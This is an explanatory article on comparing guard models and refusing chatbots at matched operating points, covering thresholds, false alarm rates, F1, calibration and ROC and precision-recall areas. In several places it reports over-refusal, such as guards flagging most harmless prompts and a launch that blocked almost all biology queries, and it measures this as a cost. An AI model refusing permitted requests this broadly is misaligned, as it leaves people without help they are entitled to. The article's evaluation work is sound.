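# Comparing refusal and moderation systems at matched operating points

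## Scores, thresholds, labels and the two kinds of error

Companies that run chatbots on large language models use two kinds of system to limit harmful use. A guard model is a separate model, often a small language model fine-tuned for the job, that classifies a prompt or response as harmful or not. A refusing model is the chat model itself, trained to decline some requests. Developers of both publish benchmark results, which buyers and researchers use to rank the systems. But each developer chooses how strict its system is and which labels it uses, so a published result reflects those choices as well as the system's ability to tell harmful text from harmless text. Comparing systems at matched operating points means first setting them to the same strictness, usually the same rate of false alarms, and then measuring how much harmful text each one catches.

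### Where the systems sit

An input guard intercepts the user's prompt before the chat model receives it, so the application can block the prompt or show a warning, as described in *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), a study of guards for Taiwanese users. An output guard checks the chat model's response, usually with the prompt as context. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind Meta's guard model of that name, treats these as two separate classification tasks. The separation matters for scoring because a prompt and its response can need different labels. A request for arson techniques is harmful, but a response that declines it, or that explains how investigators study fires, is safe. Conversely, *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an innocent question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route after several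 paragraphs. A guard's results on prompts are therefore weak evidence about its results on responses.

Most output guards wait for the finished response. HaloGuard 2.0 is a streaming guard, which scores the response token by token (the word or piece of a word that a language model produces in one step), so the application can cut the response off midway. After a flag, the application may stop the response, replace it or send it to a human reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's classifiers for biology requests to Claude Fable 5 trigger a switch to a less capable model.

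A refusing model has no separate component of this kind, because the decision and the answer are the same text. Many products combine a refusing model with separate classifiers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. A test of either product as a whole therefore measures the model's refusals and the classifiers together.

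### What the systems put out

Some guards return a score, which is higher when the text is more likely to be harmful. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, along with a yes/no flag for each category and one overall. In the guide's example, the service flags a still from a war film for violence, which scores 0.86, but not for graphic violence, which scores 0.38. Developers can use these flags or apply their own cut-offs to the scores. OpenAI warns that developers who set their own cut-offs may need to reset them over time because it keeps upgrading the underlying model.

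Other systems return a label from a fixed set. Microsoft's Azure service rates text as safe, low, medium or high severity for each of four kinds of harm, and by default blocks text rated medium or high. Developers can change the threshold, but four labels allow only three thresholds, so a developer who wants exactly 1% false alarms may find no setting that gives it. Defaults also differ a lot between providers. The adjustable filters on Google's Gemini models are off unless a developer turns them on, according to Google's *Safety settings*.

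A refusing model returns only text, so a person or another model has to decide whether that text is a refusal. This can be hard to judge. Of the 478,532 responses in the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0, 7% partly refuse and partly comply, and Lenin and colleagues label a response unsafe if it opens by declining and then gives the procedure anyway. OpenAI notes that a genuine refusal can also set off a guard if it discusses the harmful content. Because a refusing model gives no score, there is no threshold to adjust, and developers report a pair of rates instead. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines.

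### Reading a score from the first token

Many guards look as if they return only a label but have a score underneath. Llama Guard's answer begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, and adds category codes if the verdict is unsafe. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a raw number z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, take the two logits that matter and turn them into a score:

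p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

If z_unsafe is 2 and z_safe is 1, the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 12 and 11 would give the same result, and equal logits give 0.5.

The threshold is the lowest score at which the system flags an item. Wang and Li offer presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with lower thresholds flagging more items. *SEALGuard* (2025), a guard for Southeast Asian languages, has no visible threshold. It takes the most probable first token as its verdict, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 as long as "safe" and "unsafe" are the two most probable tokens. When a guard outputs only a word, its strictness has usually been set this way, without anyone weighing misses against false alarms.

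The score can be computed in more than one way, and the results can differ. Chu and colleagues use probabilities over the whole vocabulary and set the unsafe score to 0.10 if the guard answers "safe" with probability 0.90. If "unsafe" had probability 0.06 and other tokens shared the remaining 0.04, the two-token formula would give 0.06 / 0.96, or 0.0625. The difference is small, but it can matter at thresholds set for very low false alarm rates. The two-token formula also requires each label to be a single token, which *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) checked for every model it tested.

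Qwen3Guard, a rival guard from Alibaba, seems able to support an adjustable threshold, although Wang and Li argue that it cannot because it writes its verdict inside a line of structured text. The verdict word comes from token probabilities like any other word, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports calibration errors for three sizes of Qwen3Guard, which requires a probability for every item. A score is unavailable when a hosted service returns the words but withholds the probabilities.

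A guard model's score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of harm. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of nine guards on twelve datasets, or how well each guard's confidence matched its accuracy. They grouped predictions into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The best guard on prompts, WildGuard, had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points, and several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. Setting two guards' thresholds to 0.5 therefore does not make them equally strict.

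A poorly calibrated guard can still be compared with others. If its scores are too extreme but in the right order, changing the threshold fixes the problem. It is a more serious problem when many scores share the same value. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. Moving the threshold between those values changes almost nothing, and with false alarms held to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

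### One guard at two thresholds

Take an invented test set of 1,000 items, of which human labellers marked 200 as harmful. A guard with its threshold at 0.5 produces this confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (200) | 150 | 50 |
| Harmless (800) | 40 | 760 |

The guard makes two kinds of error: 50 misses, or false negatives, and 40 false alarms, or false positives. The usual measures are all ratios of these counts. At a lower threshold of 0.3, the guard flags everything it flagged before, plus 30 more harmful items and 80 more harmless ones.

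| Measure | Definition | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | harmful items / all items | 200/1,000 = 20% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| True positive rate (TPR, or recall) | flagged harmful items / all harmful items | 150/200 = 75% | 180/200 = 90% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | flagged harmless items / all harmless items | 40/800 = 5% | 120/800 = 15% |
| Precision | flagged harmful items / all flagged items | 150/190 = 79% | 180/300 = 60% |
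| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The operating point is the pair of TPR and FPR at one setting. This guard's operating point moved from (75%, 5%) to (90%, 15%) with no change to the model, and its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell by five points. F1 is the metric that guard papers most often report in their headline tables.

Precision and F1 also depend on prevalence, which is a property of the test set, not the guard. Chu and colleagues' test set has 665 prompts, 20% of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 harmful prompts and raised 14 false alarms on the other 532. Those counts give a TPR of 56.4%, an FPR of 2.6%, a precision of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.68, all matching the paper. In the larger pool of prompts that Chu and colleagues assembled to resemble real use, only 7.18% are harmful. At that prevalence, the same TPR and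 FPR would give a precision of about 0.62 and an F1 of about 0.59.

Error rates also depend on what counts as one item. *DreamGuard* (2026), a paper on guards for AI agents, treats a whole sequence of actions as one item and counts it as flagged if the guard flags any step. If errors were independent, a guard with a 1% false alarm rate per step would flag nearly 10% of harmless ten-step sequences.

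A system's setting can include more than one threshold. HaloGuard 2.0 flags a response when any one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard with separate thresholds for prompts and responses. Each combination of thresholds gives one operating point on a given test set.

Companies sometimes publish an overall flag rate that looks like an FPR. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That is the share of all sessions flagged, whether correctly or not (the comparable figure for the invented guard at 0.5 is 19%). If harmful sessions are rare, it puts a rough upper limit on the share of harmless sessions flagged, but it doesn't measure how many harmful sessions are missed.

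### Two meanings of "better"

If the two threshold columns above came from two companies that each published its F1, a reader would conclude that the first company had the better guard, even though the guards are identical. Something close to this happens in practice. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), on a guard for Bangla, sets the same classifier's threshold at 0.43 for its reported experiments with chat models and at 0.35 for deployments that need higher recall. Someone who deploys the guard at 0.35 gets a different operating point from the one behind those experiments.

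Someone wants to know which of two systems is better, and for what use. The systems have different defaults and different labels, and each has published scores. "Better" can mean two things here.

"Better" can mean better as shipped, at the setting users get. This is the relevant meaning for a customer who cannot change the setting, or realistically never will, and the answer depends on how bad each kind of error is. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 in the example catches 30 more harmful items but raises 80 more false alarms. On traffic with that prevalence, the stricter setting is worth having if a miss is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. That might well be true for a children's service, and might not be for a coding assistant.

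"Better" can also mean better at telling harmful items from harmless ones, so that the harmful items tend to get higher scores regardless of the threshold. This sense matters more to developers who will set their own threshold and to researchers who want to know if a training method works.

Published results often cover only one of these. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. That figure summarises performance over all thresholds. The document has no error rates for the default flag, so developers who rely on it cannot look up how often it is wrong.

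The two meanings also get mixed when a developer improves a system. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, and in August 2026 it announced an update that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which it says made the classifier better at separating benign from dual-use requests. The new boundary also lets through many requests that the old one blocked as a safety margin. Users are clearly better off with the new version as shipped, but we can't tell from the 85% figure alone how much of the reduction comes from better discrimination and how much from a more lenient boundary. That would require the TPR on harmful requests before and after the change, and Anthropic reports only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on them.

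## Why results at default thresholds mislead

A system's result at a single threshold depends on its discrimination, or how well it separates harmful items from harmless ones, and on how strict the threshold is. Default thresholds differ in strictness, so a system can rank first when all are tested at their defaults because its threshold suits the test, even if another system has better discrimination.

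The first premise, that moving a threshold changes a system's score, is arithmetic. The invented guard above lost five points of F1 when only its threshold changed. The second premise, that default thresholds produce different false alarm rates, is empirical, and the argument is stronger when the differences are larger. If every default produced about the same false alarm rate, a ranking at defaults would be roughly right. In practice the rates can differ by tens of percentage points, which is enough to reverse rankings.

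### One guard trained twice

The clearest evidence, now more than two years old, comes from *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024). Annotators labeled conversations with a chat model as safe, as one of several kinds of harm, or as "Needs Caution" if the case was ambiguous. The researchers, from Nvidia, then fine-tuned Meta's original Llama Guard twice, each time on 11,000 samples. They counted Needs Caution as unsafe for the Defensive version and safe for the Permissive version, but otherwise trained both the same way.

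For three datasets they reported both F1, at a single threshold, and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, across all thresholds.

| Test set | AUPRC, Defensive | AUPRC, Permissive | F1, Defensive | F1, Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Aegis | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The AUPRC figures are almost identical, which suggests that the two versions are about equally good at telling harmful from harmless text. But their F1 scores differ by nine points on two of the three datasets, with Permissive higher on OpenAI Moderation and Defensive higher on Aegis. A buyer who looked only at F1 would therefore choose a different version depending on which of these two datasets they used.

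Two guards can have equal AUPRC without being interchangeable, but another result supports the same conclusion. In their calibration study, Liu and colleagues gave each guard a single space as the prompt. Defensive gave it an unsafe score of 0.71 and Permissive gave it 0.47, so only Defensive flags the blank prompt at a threshold of 0.5. In logits, the gap between the two scores is almost exactly 1.

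Liu and colleagues then corrected each guard for this bias by dividing the probability of each label by the probability the guard gave that label on the blank prompt. On each of seven prompt datasets, the calibration errors of the two versions differed by 4.6 to 14.5 percentage points before the correction and by at most 3 points after it. We would expect roughly this result if Permissive were just Defensive with a constant subtracted from every logit difference, which has the same effect as raising Defensive's threshold.

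The gap between the two metrics is even larger for some other systems that Ghosh and colleagues tested. On the Aegis test set, OpenAI's moderation service ranked the items well, with an AUPRC of 0.895, but its F1 was only 0.34. With an AUPRC that high, it is unlikely that many of its flags were wrong, so the service probably caught only about a fifth of the harmful items.

Before Nvidia's fine-tuning, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.930 and an F1 of 0.62 on the same data. The Defensive version's F1 was much higher, at 0.85, but its AUPRC was only 0.011 higher, so most of the F1 gain probably came from stricter verdicts.

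### How far apart the defaults are

Even successive versions of one product can behave very differently. Liu and colleagues measured both error rates for three generations of Llama Guard. The table gives their results on two sets of chat model responses, with miss rates converted to TPR.

| Guard | HarmBench, TPR | HarmBench, FPR | BeaverTails, TPR | BeaverTails, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 53.0% | 12.9% | 53.8% | 8.5% |
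| Llama Guard 2 | 78.5% | 19.3% | 60.9% | 7.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96.3% | 35.3% | 54.0% | 4.0% |

On HarmBench, F1 is 0.63 for Llama Guard, 0.78 for Llama Guard 2 and 0.81 for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 2 is probably a real improvement on the first version, since the TPR rose by 25 points and the FPR by only 6. It is much less clear that Llama Guard 3 improves on Llama Guard 2. It catches 18 points more of the harmful responses but also flags 16 points more of the harmless ones, and Llama Guard 2 might do the same with a lower threshold.

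Llama Guard 3 has the highest false alarm rate of the three guards on HarmBench and the lowest on BeaverTails, with the same weights and the same default threshold. So a guard's strictness has to be measured on the data used for the comparison, since a single measurement can't correct for it on every dataset.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) covers a wider range of systems. It combined seven safety benchmarks into one test of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, and asked each system whether to flag each item. Among the general-purpose chat models acting as moderators, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size, flagged 10% and missed 54%. Four dedicated guards differed less, but their false alarm rates still ranged from 3.8% to 18.7% and their miss rates from 10.9% to 50.2%.

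These rates depend partly on how the answers were labelled, so they shouldn't be read as anyone's policy. Hu's prompt offered two answers, (A) to flag the item and (B) to leave it, and in a further test Hu swapped the letters. On a benchmark of everyday moral judgements, OLMo 2 flagged 3% of the harmless items and 20% of the harmful ones with the original prompt, but 73% and 98% with the letters swapped. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look harmful, the swap cut Llama 3.1's false alarms from 97% to 33%, while its misses rose only from 0% to 3%. The swap may have improved Llama's scores, or it may only have moved the model away from an extremely strict setting; two operating points aren't enough to tell. Either way, a ranking of these models based on the original prompt would partly reflect how often each tends to choose the letter A.

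For some guards, the usual threshold of 0.5 also gives a lower F1, the metric that papers report, than another threshold would. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested three systems at different thresholds on *SEA-SafeguardBench*, their benchmark in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. The F1 of two fine-tuned guards, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, peaked at a threshold of around 0.1. The F1 of Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model with no safety fine-tuning, hardly changed. A comparison at 0.5 therefore lowers the two guards' scores relative to Gemma's. On responses, Llama Guard 3 has a higher AUPRC than Gemma (0.777 against 0.750).

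This doesn't make 0.1 the right threshold. Tasawong and colleagues appear to have run the sweep on the benchmark items themselves, which would somewhat inflate the peak F1. Most of the benchmark is about evenly split between safe and harmful items, which favours low thresholds. On traffic with few harmful prompts, F1 would peak at a higher threshold.

### F1 depends on the share of harmful items

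Strictness and prevalence interact, which makes F1 at the default harder still to interpret. If π is the prevalence, then:

F1 = 2π × TPR / (π + π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

A guard's F1 score depends on the share of test items that are harmful, even when its operating point stays the same. F1 is twice the share of items that are both harmful and flagged, divided by the sum of the share that are harmful and the share that are flagged. A guard with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 15% scores 0.85 when half the items are harmful, 0.74 when a quarter are and 0.36 when one in twenty is.

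Prevalence affects some guards' F1 more than others', so it can change their ranking. The table below uses the average error rates Hu reports for the four dedicated guards to calculate the F1 each would have at three levels of prevalence. The last row is a rule that flags everything.

| System | TPR | FPR | F1, 50% harmful | F1, 20% harmful | F1, 5% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 89.1% | 13.1% | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
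| Aegis 7B | 83.3% | 18.7% | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 65.5% | 4.8% | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 49.8% | 3.8% | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

WildGuard ranks first by F1 when half the items are harmful and third when 5% are, while Llama Guard 3 moves from third to first. The rates for WildGuard and Aegis are slightly too favorable because each was trained on data that overlaps with one of Hu's benchmarks. Strict guards score higher on F1 when harmful items are common, because most errors are then misses, and lenient guards score higher when harmful items are rare, because most errors are then false alarms. The share of harmful items in the test set therefore strongly affects which guard looks best at its default threshold.

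Differences in the share of harmful items probably explain much of the reversal between Defensive and Permissive. By Liu and colleagues' counts, 31% of the OpenAI Moderation dataset and 13% of ToxicChat are harmful, and Permissive did better on both. More than half of the Aegis test set is harmful, and Defensive did better there, although that result also depends on how the Needs Caution items are treated.

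The last row of the table is a rule that flags every item, whatever the text says. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the prevalence, π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). On a balanced test set that is 0.67, which is higher than ShieldGemma's score. The Aegis test set has 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 marked Needs Caution. Flagging all of them would score between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on whether the Needs Caution items count as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's service scored 0.34 on this set and the original Llama Guard scored 0.62, both below that range.

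*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, found the same problem in R-Judge, which asks a model to judge whether records of agents at work are safe or unsafe. Of its 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models in the audit scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

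Two models above the baseline in the audit have about the same F1, R-Judge's headline metric, but very different false-positive rates. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.702 and wrongly flagged only 3% of the safe records. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 96% of them, and its other published figures imply that it also flagged practically all of the unsafe records, which gives an F1 of about 0.70. o3-mini is a usable judge, while Llama 3.1 8B is barely distinguishable from the flag-everything rule.

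Wang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe records flagged and the share of safe records passed. The flag-everything rule scores 0.5 on this metric at any prevalence, while Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.52 and o3-mini scores 0.76. Balanced accuracy is clearly better than F1 because it doesn't depend on prevalence, but it still depends on how strict the threshold is.

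### The case for comparing defaults

Results at default settings are still useful, because most users never change the default. Choosing a sensible default is part of a developer's job, and a guard that ranks items very well but catches only a fifth of the harmful ones at its default setting has a real defect. Some products, such as hosted services that return only verdicts, don't let users change the setting at all. A comparison at other settings is little help to a customer choosing between two such products.

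This customer needs both error rates, measured on data like their own. Hu combines the two into a single total at a given prevalence, counting each miss as some number of false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are harmful. At the rates in the table above, WildGuard would raise about 124 false alarms and miss 5 harmful items, Llama Guard 3 would raise 46 and miss 17, and ShieldGemma would raise 36 and miss 25. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the totals are 179, 218 and 287, and WildGuard is the best choice. If the two errors are equally bad, WildGuard is the worst of the three, but using no guard at all is better than using any of them, because the total is then only the 50 misses.

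F1 can't replace this calculation. At the same 5% prevalence, it ranks WildGuard below both of the others, which is the wrong order for anyone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Published rates are also no substitute for the customer's own data. A customer who adopted Llama Guard 3 for its 4% false alarm rate on BeaverTails could see a much higher rate if their traffic looked more like HarmBench.

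Comparing systems at their default settings is a sound way to judge which is better as shipped, but it can't establish that a training method produces a better classifier.

### One threshold of 0.5 for every system

Two papers from 2026 defend the simpler rule of scoring every system at a threshold of 0.5. *Safety Reconstructed* introduces LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain the text. It defends 0.5 by arguing that the best threshold depends on the share of harmful items in real use, which developers often don't know. It adds that the guards' training data already mixes datasets with many different shares of harmful items. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to imitate Llama Guard 3 and run on ordinary processors. They argue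 that a fixed threshold makes any two scores directly comparable and prevents tuning each model to its own best operating point before the comparison.

Results at a threshold of 0.5 aren't directly comparable, because 0.5 isn't equally strict on every guard. The results in both papers support this. *Safety Reconstructed* tests guards on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. At 0.5, ShieldGemma 27B flags 2% of them and IBM's Granite Guardian 2B flags 72%. Among the models that Cruz Filho and colleagues tested, false alarm rates on harmless prompts range from 3.8% to 25.2%.

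The rankings in *Safety Reconstructed* also depend on the metric. LLaDA-Guard has the best average F1 of 13 guards, at 0.849, but comes fifth on AUPRC, at 0.927. The differences among the top guards are small on average but larger on individual datasets. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard 8B has the higher AUPRC (0.898 against 0.845), and LLaDA-Guard has the higher F1 (0.776 against 0.689). ShieldGemma 2B is a more extreme case. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of chat model responses of which about half are harmful, its AUPRC is 0.909 but its F1 is 0.262, well below the roughly 0.67 it would get by flagging everything. A threshold of 0.5 therefore seems unrepresentative for that guard.

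*Safety Reconstructed* also makes an exception to the uniform rule. Qwen3Guard can label an item safe, unsafe or "controversial", and the paper runs it in strict mode, which counts controversial items as unsafe, on the grounds that this mode performs best. That amounts to choosing an operating point by its results. The choice may have raised Qwen3Guard's average score, but it probably lowered its score on ToxicChat, where harmful prompts are rare and false alarms weigh heavily.

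*Safety Reconstructed* takes high F1 and slightly lower AUPRC as a sign that LLaDA-Guard has "a more usable safety score". This is reasonable for the guard as shipped, since LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average calibration error of the guards tested, and someone who leaves the threshold at 0.5 may well be better off with it. Even then, 0.5 isn't a neutral choice, because the paper derives it by assuming that harmful and harmless items are equally common. If only 5% of items were harmful, a text that LLaDA-Guard scored at exactly 0.5 would have a 5% chance of being harmful, even if the guard modeled both kinds of text perfectly.

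Calibrating every guard with temperature scaling, the standard method, would not fix the problem with a default threshold of 0.5. The method divides the logits by a positive constant fitted on labelled data, which never moves a score across 0.5. Hu applied it to six general-purpose models and cut their calibration errors by a factor of between 2.8 and 6, but no verdict changed. After scaling, Llama 3.1 8B would still flag 85% of harmless items.

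A correction that shifts scores, like the blank-prompt method, can change verdicts, but even perfect calibration wouldn't match guards' operating points. If 20% of items are harmful, a guard that gives every item a score of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, yet it flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5. An equally calibrated guard that better separates harmful from harmless items would flag some items at that threshold and raise some false alarms.

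A fixed threshold can also mislead researchers about their own methods. Cruz Filho and colleagues trained one of their small models with and without extra weight on the rarer harmful categories. Without the weighting, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 48.7% to 26.0%, false alarms fell from 16.7% to 9.0%, and average F1 over the seven harm categories fell by 0.17. They conclude that the weighting is the only decisive part of their training method. They also note that the drop in false alarms is not a real improvement, because the unweighted model flags less of everything. The same reasoning applies to at least part of the F1 drop, which a lower threshold might have recovered.

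It probably wouldn't have recovered all of it. Raising a threshold usually removes false alarms faster than correct flags, but here both fell by almost half, as they would if flags were discarded at random. So the weighting may have improved discrimination as well, though an experiment at one threshold can't show by how much.

The other half of Cruz Filho and colleagues' defence is stronger. If researchers may pick each system's threshold after seeing the test results, every system gets an inflated score, and the system whose thresholds they explored most gets the most inflated one. A fixed threshold of 0.5 prevents this and is easy to check, unlike a vague assurance that the baselines were "tuned".

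Besides using a fixed number, researchers can protect a comparison by setting every threshold by the same rule on separate labelled data and leaving it unchanged for the test. Cruz Filho and colleagues built optional threshold tuning into their system but left it off because their development data contained no harmless prompts. Tuning on that data would have lowered every threshold, since there was no penalty for false alarms. That was a good reason not to tune on it, but adding harmless prompts would have removed the problem.

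## ROC curves, areas under them and Pareto comparisons

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a guard's TPR against its FPR at every possible threshold, so it doesn't depend on the threshold the developer chose. If one guard's curve lies above another's everywhere, that guard catches more harmful text at any given false alarm rate and is the better classifier on that data. Often the curves cross, and then the better guard depends on how many false alarms the user can accept.

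### Building a curve from ten scores

Suppose a guard scores five harmful and five harmless prompts. We can draw its ROC curve by sorting the prompts by score, setting a threshold above the highest score, and lowering it one score at a time.

| Threshold | Newly flagged | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | nothing | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | harmful | 0% | 20% |
| 0.90 | harmful | 0% | 40% |
| 0.80 | harmless | 20% | 40% |
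| 0.70 | harmful | 20% | 60% |
| 0.60 | one harmful, one harmless | 40% | 80% |
| 0.40 | harmless | 60% | 80% |
| 0.30 | harmful | 60% | 100% |
| 0.20 | harmless | 80% | 100% |
| 0.10 | harmless | 100% | 100% |

The curve moves up a fifth for each harmful prompt and right a fifth for each harmless one. A perfect guard's curve goes straight up the left side and then across the top, while random scores follow the diagonal on average.

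Two prompts share the score 0.60, so no threshold can separate them and the curve takes one diagonal step. Provost and Fawcett's algorithm for drawing the curve, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, adds a point only after counting every item with the same score. Counting the harmful item first would make the guard look better than it is. Ties matter a lot for reasoning guards whose scores are nearly all zero or one, because most of the curve then consists of straight lines between the few operating points that a threshold can produce.

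### What the areas measure

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect guard and 0.5 for guessing. For the ten prompts it is 0.78. AUROC equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. The ten prompts form 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompt scores higher in 19 pairs and ties in one, which gives 19.5/25, or 0.78 again. AUROC is also the average TPR when every FPR from 0% to 100% counts equally.

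A partial area covers a limited range of FPRs. Between 0% and 20%, the example curve has an area of 0.08 out of a possible 0.20, so its average TPR over that range is 40%.

A common way to calculate AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is to average the precisions measured each time the threshold reaches another harmful item. The five precisions here are 1, 1, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.63, so AUPRC is 0.81.

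Prevalence affects AUPRC but not AUROC. If the test set contained ten copies of each harmless prompt, only 9% of the prompts would be harmful. Every FPR and TPR would stay the same, and so would AUROC. AUPRC would fall from 0.81 to 0.51, because each false alarm would become ten. Random scores have an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence. Harmful items are rarer in ToxicChat than in the Aegis test set, which probably accounts for part of the gap between the Defensive guard's high AUPRC on Aegis and its much lower one on ToxicChat.

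Adding harmless prompts to a benchmark leaves AUROC unchanged only if they resemble the existing harmless ones. Adding a thousand easy ones, such as requests for recipes, will raise almost any guard's AUROC without making the guard any better.

The areas also differ in which mistakes they penalise most. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write both as averages over thresholds t, where t takes the score of each harmful item in turn and π is the prevalence:

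AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all items flagged at t]

Dividing by the share of items flagged gives false alarms more weight at high thresholds, where the guard flags few items. In the example, swapping the scores of the harmless prompt at 0.80 and the harmful one at 0.70 would raise AUROC by 0.04 and AUPRC by 0.05. Swapping the pair at 0.40 and 0.30 would raise AUROC by the same 0.04 but AUPRC by only 0.018.

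### Two guards whose curves cross

Take two invented guards, A and B, with these TPRs:

| | FPR 1% | FPR 5% | FPR 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Guard B | 20% | 65% | 95% |

If we join the points with straight lines and add the corners where a guard flags nothing or everything, we get two curves that cross at an FPR of about 9%. The areas under them are as follows.

| Measure | Guard A | Guard B |
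|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.859 | 0.918 |
| Average TPR, FPR from 0% to 20% | 0.695 | 0.690 |
| Average TPR, FPR from 0% to 5% | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| AUPRC, 50% harmful | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC, 1% harmful | 0.21 | 0.11 |

B has a clearly higher AUROC, but it would be a bad choice for a chatbot that can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless prompts. At that rate, A catches two and a half times as many harmful prompts as B. B's entire lead in AUROC comes from false positive rates above 20%, which few chatbots could tolerate.

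A partial area solves the problem only if its range is narrow enough. Guards A and B have nearly equal partial areas up to an FPR of 20%, but A's is much larger up to 5%. B has a slightly higher AUPRC on a balanced test set, while A's is much higher when 1% of the items are harmful. AUPRC on a balanced benchmark therefore doesn't show which guard is better where harmful prompts are rare.

The ROC curves of real guards also cross. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested language models as safety classifiers with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but it helped only where more false alarms were acceptable, and the models did better without it at very low FPRs.

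Classifiers' ROC curves often cross. Provost and Fawcett report that in an earlier study of ten standard datasets, only one dataset had a classifier whose curve was on top throughout. In a separate study of six medical datasets, none did.

### The dispute over area measures

Researchers have argued for more than two decades about whether the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is a sound way to rank classifiers. Provost and Fawcett object that the classifier with the largest area may not be the best one for a particular use, and that any single number has this problem. In their example, two systems rank 100 cases, half of them positive. The first puts 20 of the positives at the top, the second puts 20 of the negatives at the bottom, and each orders the remaining cases at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.70, but the first is better for selecting fewer than 50 cases and the second is better for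 selecting more.

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, makes a more fundamental objection to AUROC. If we know how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, we can find the threshold that does the least total harm. We seldom know this ratio exactly, so a reasonable measure would average the least harm over many possible ratios, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Hand proves that AUROC is equivalent to such an average, but with weights that depend on how the classifier's own scores are distributed. Comparing two guards by AUROC is therefore like assuming that misses matter more for one guard than for the other, although the harm from a miss does not depend on which guard made it.

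Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. By default, the weights are highest where the two errors are equally bad and fall to zero where only one of them matters. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) say that the measure is now widely used. The default isn't an obvious fit for moderation, where one error may be many times as bad as the other, but Hand recommends that researchers who have a view about the errors' relative severity use their own weights and also report the default version.

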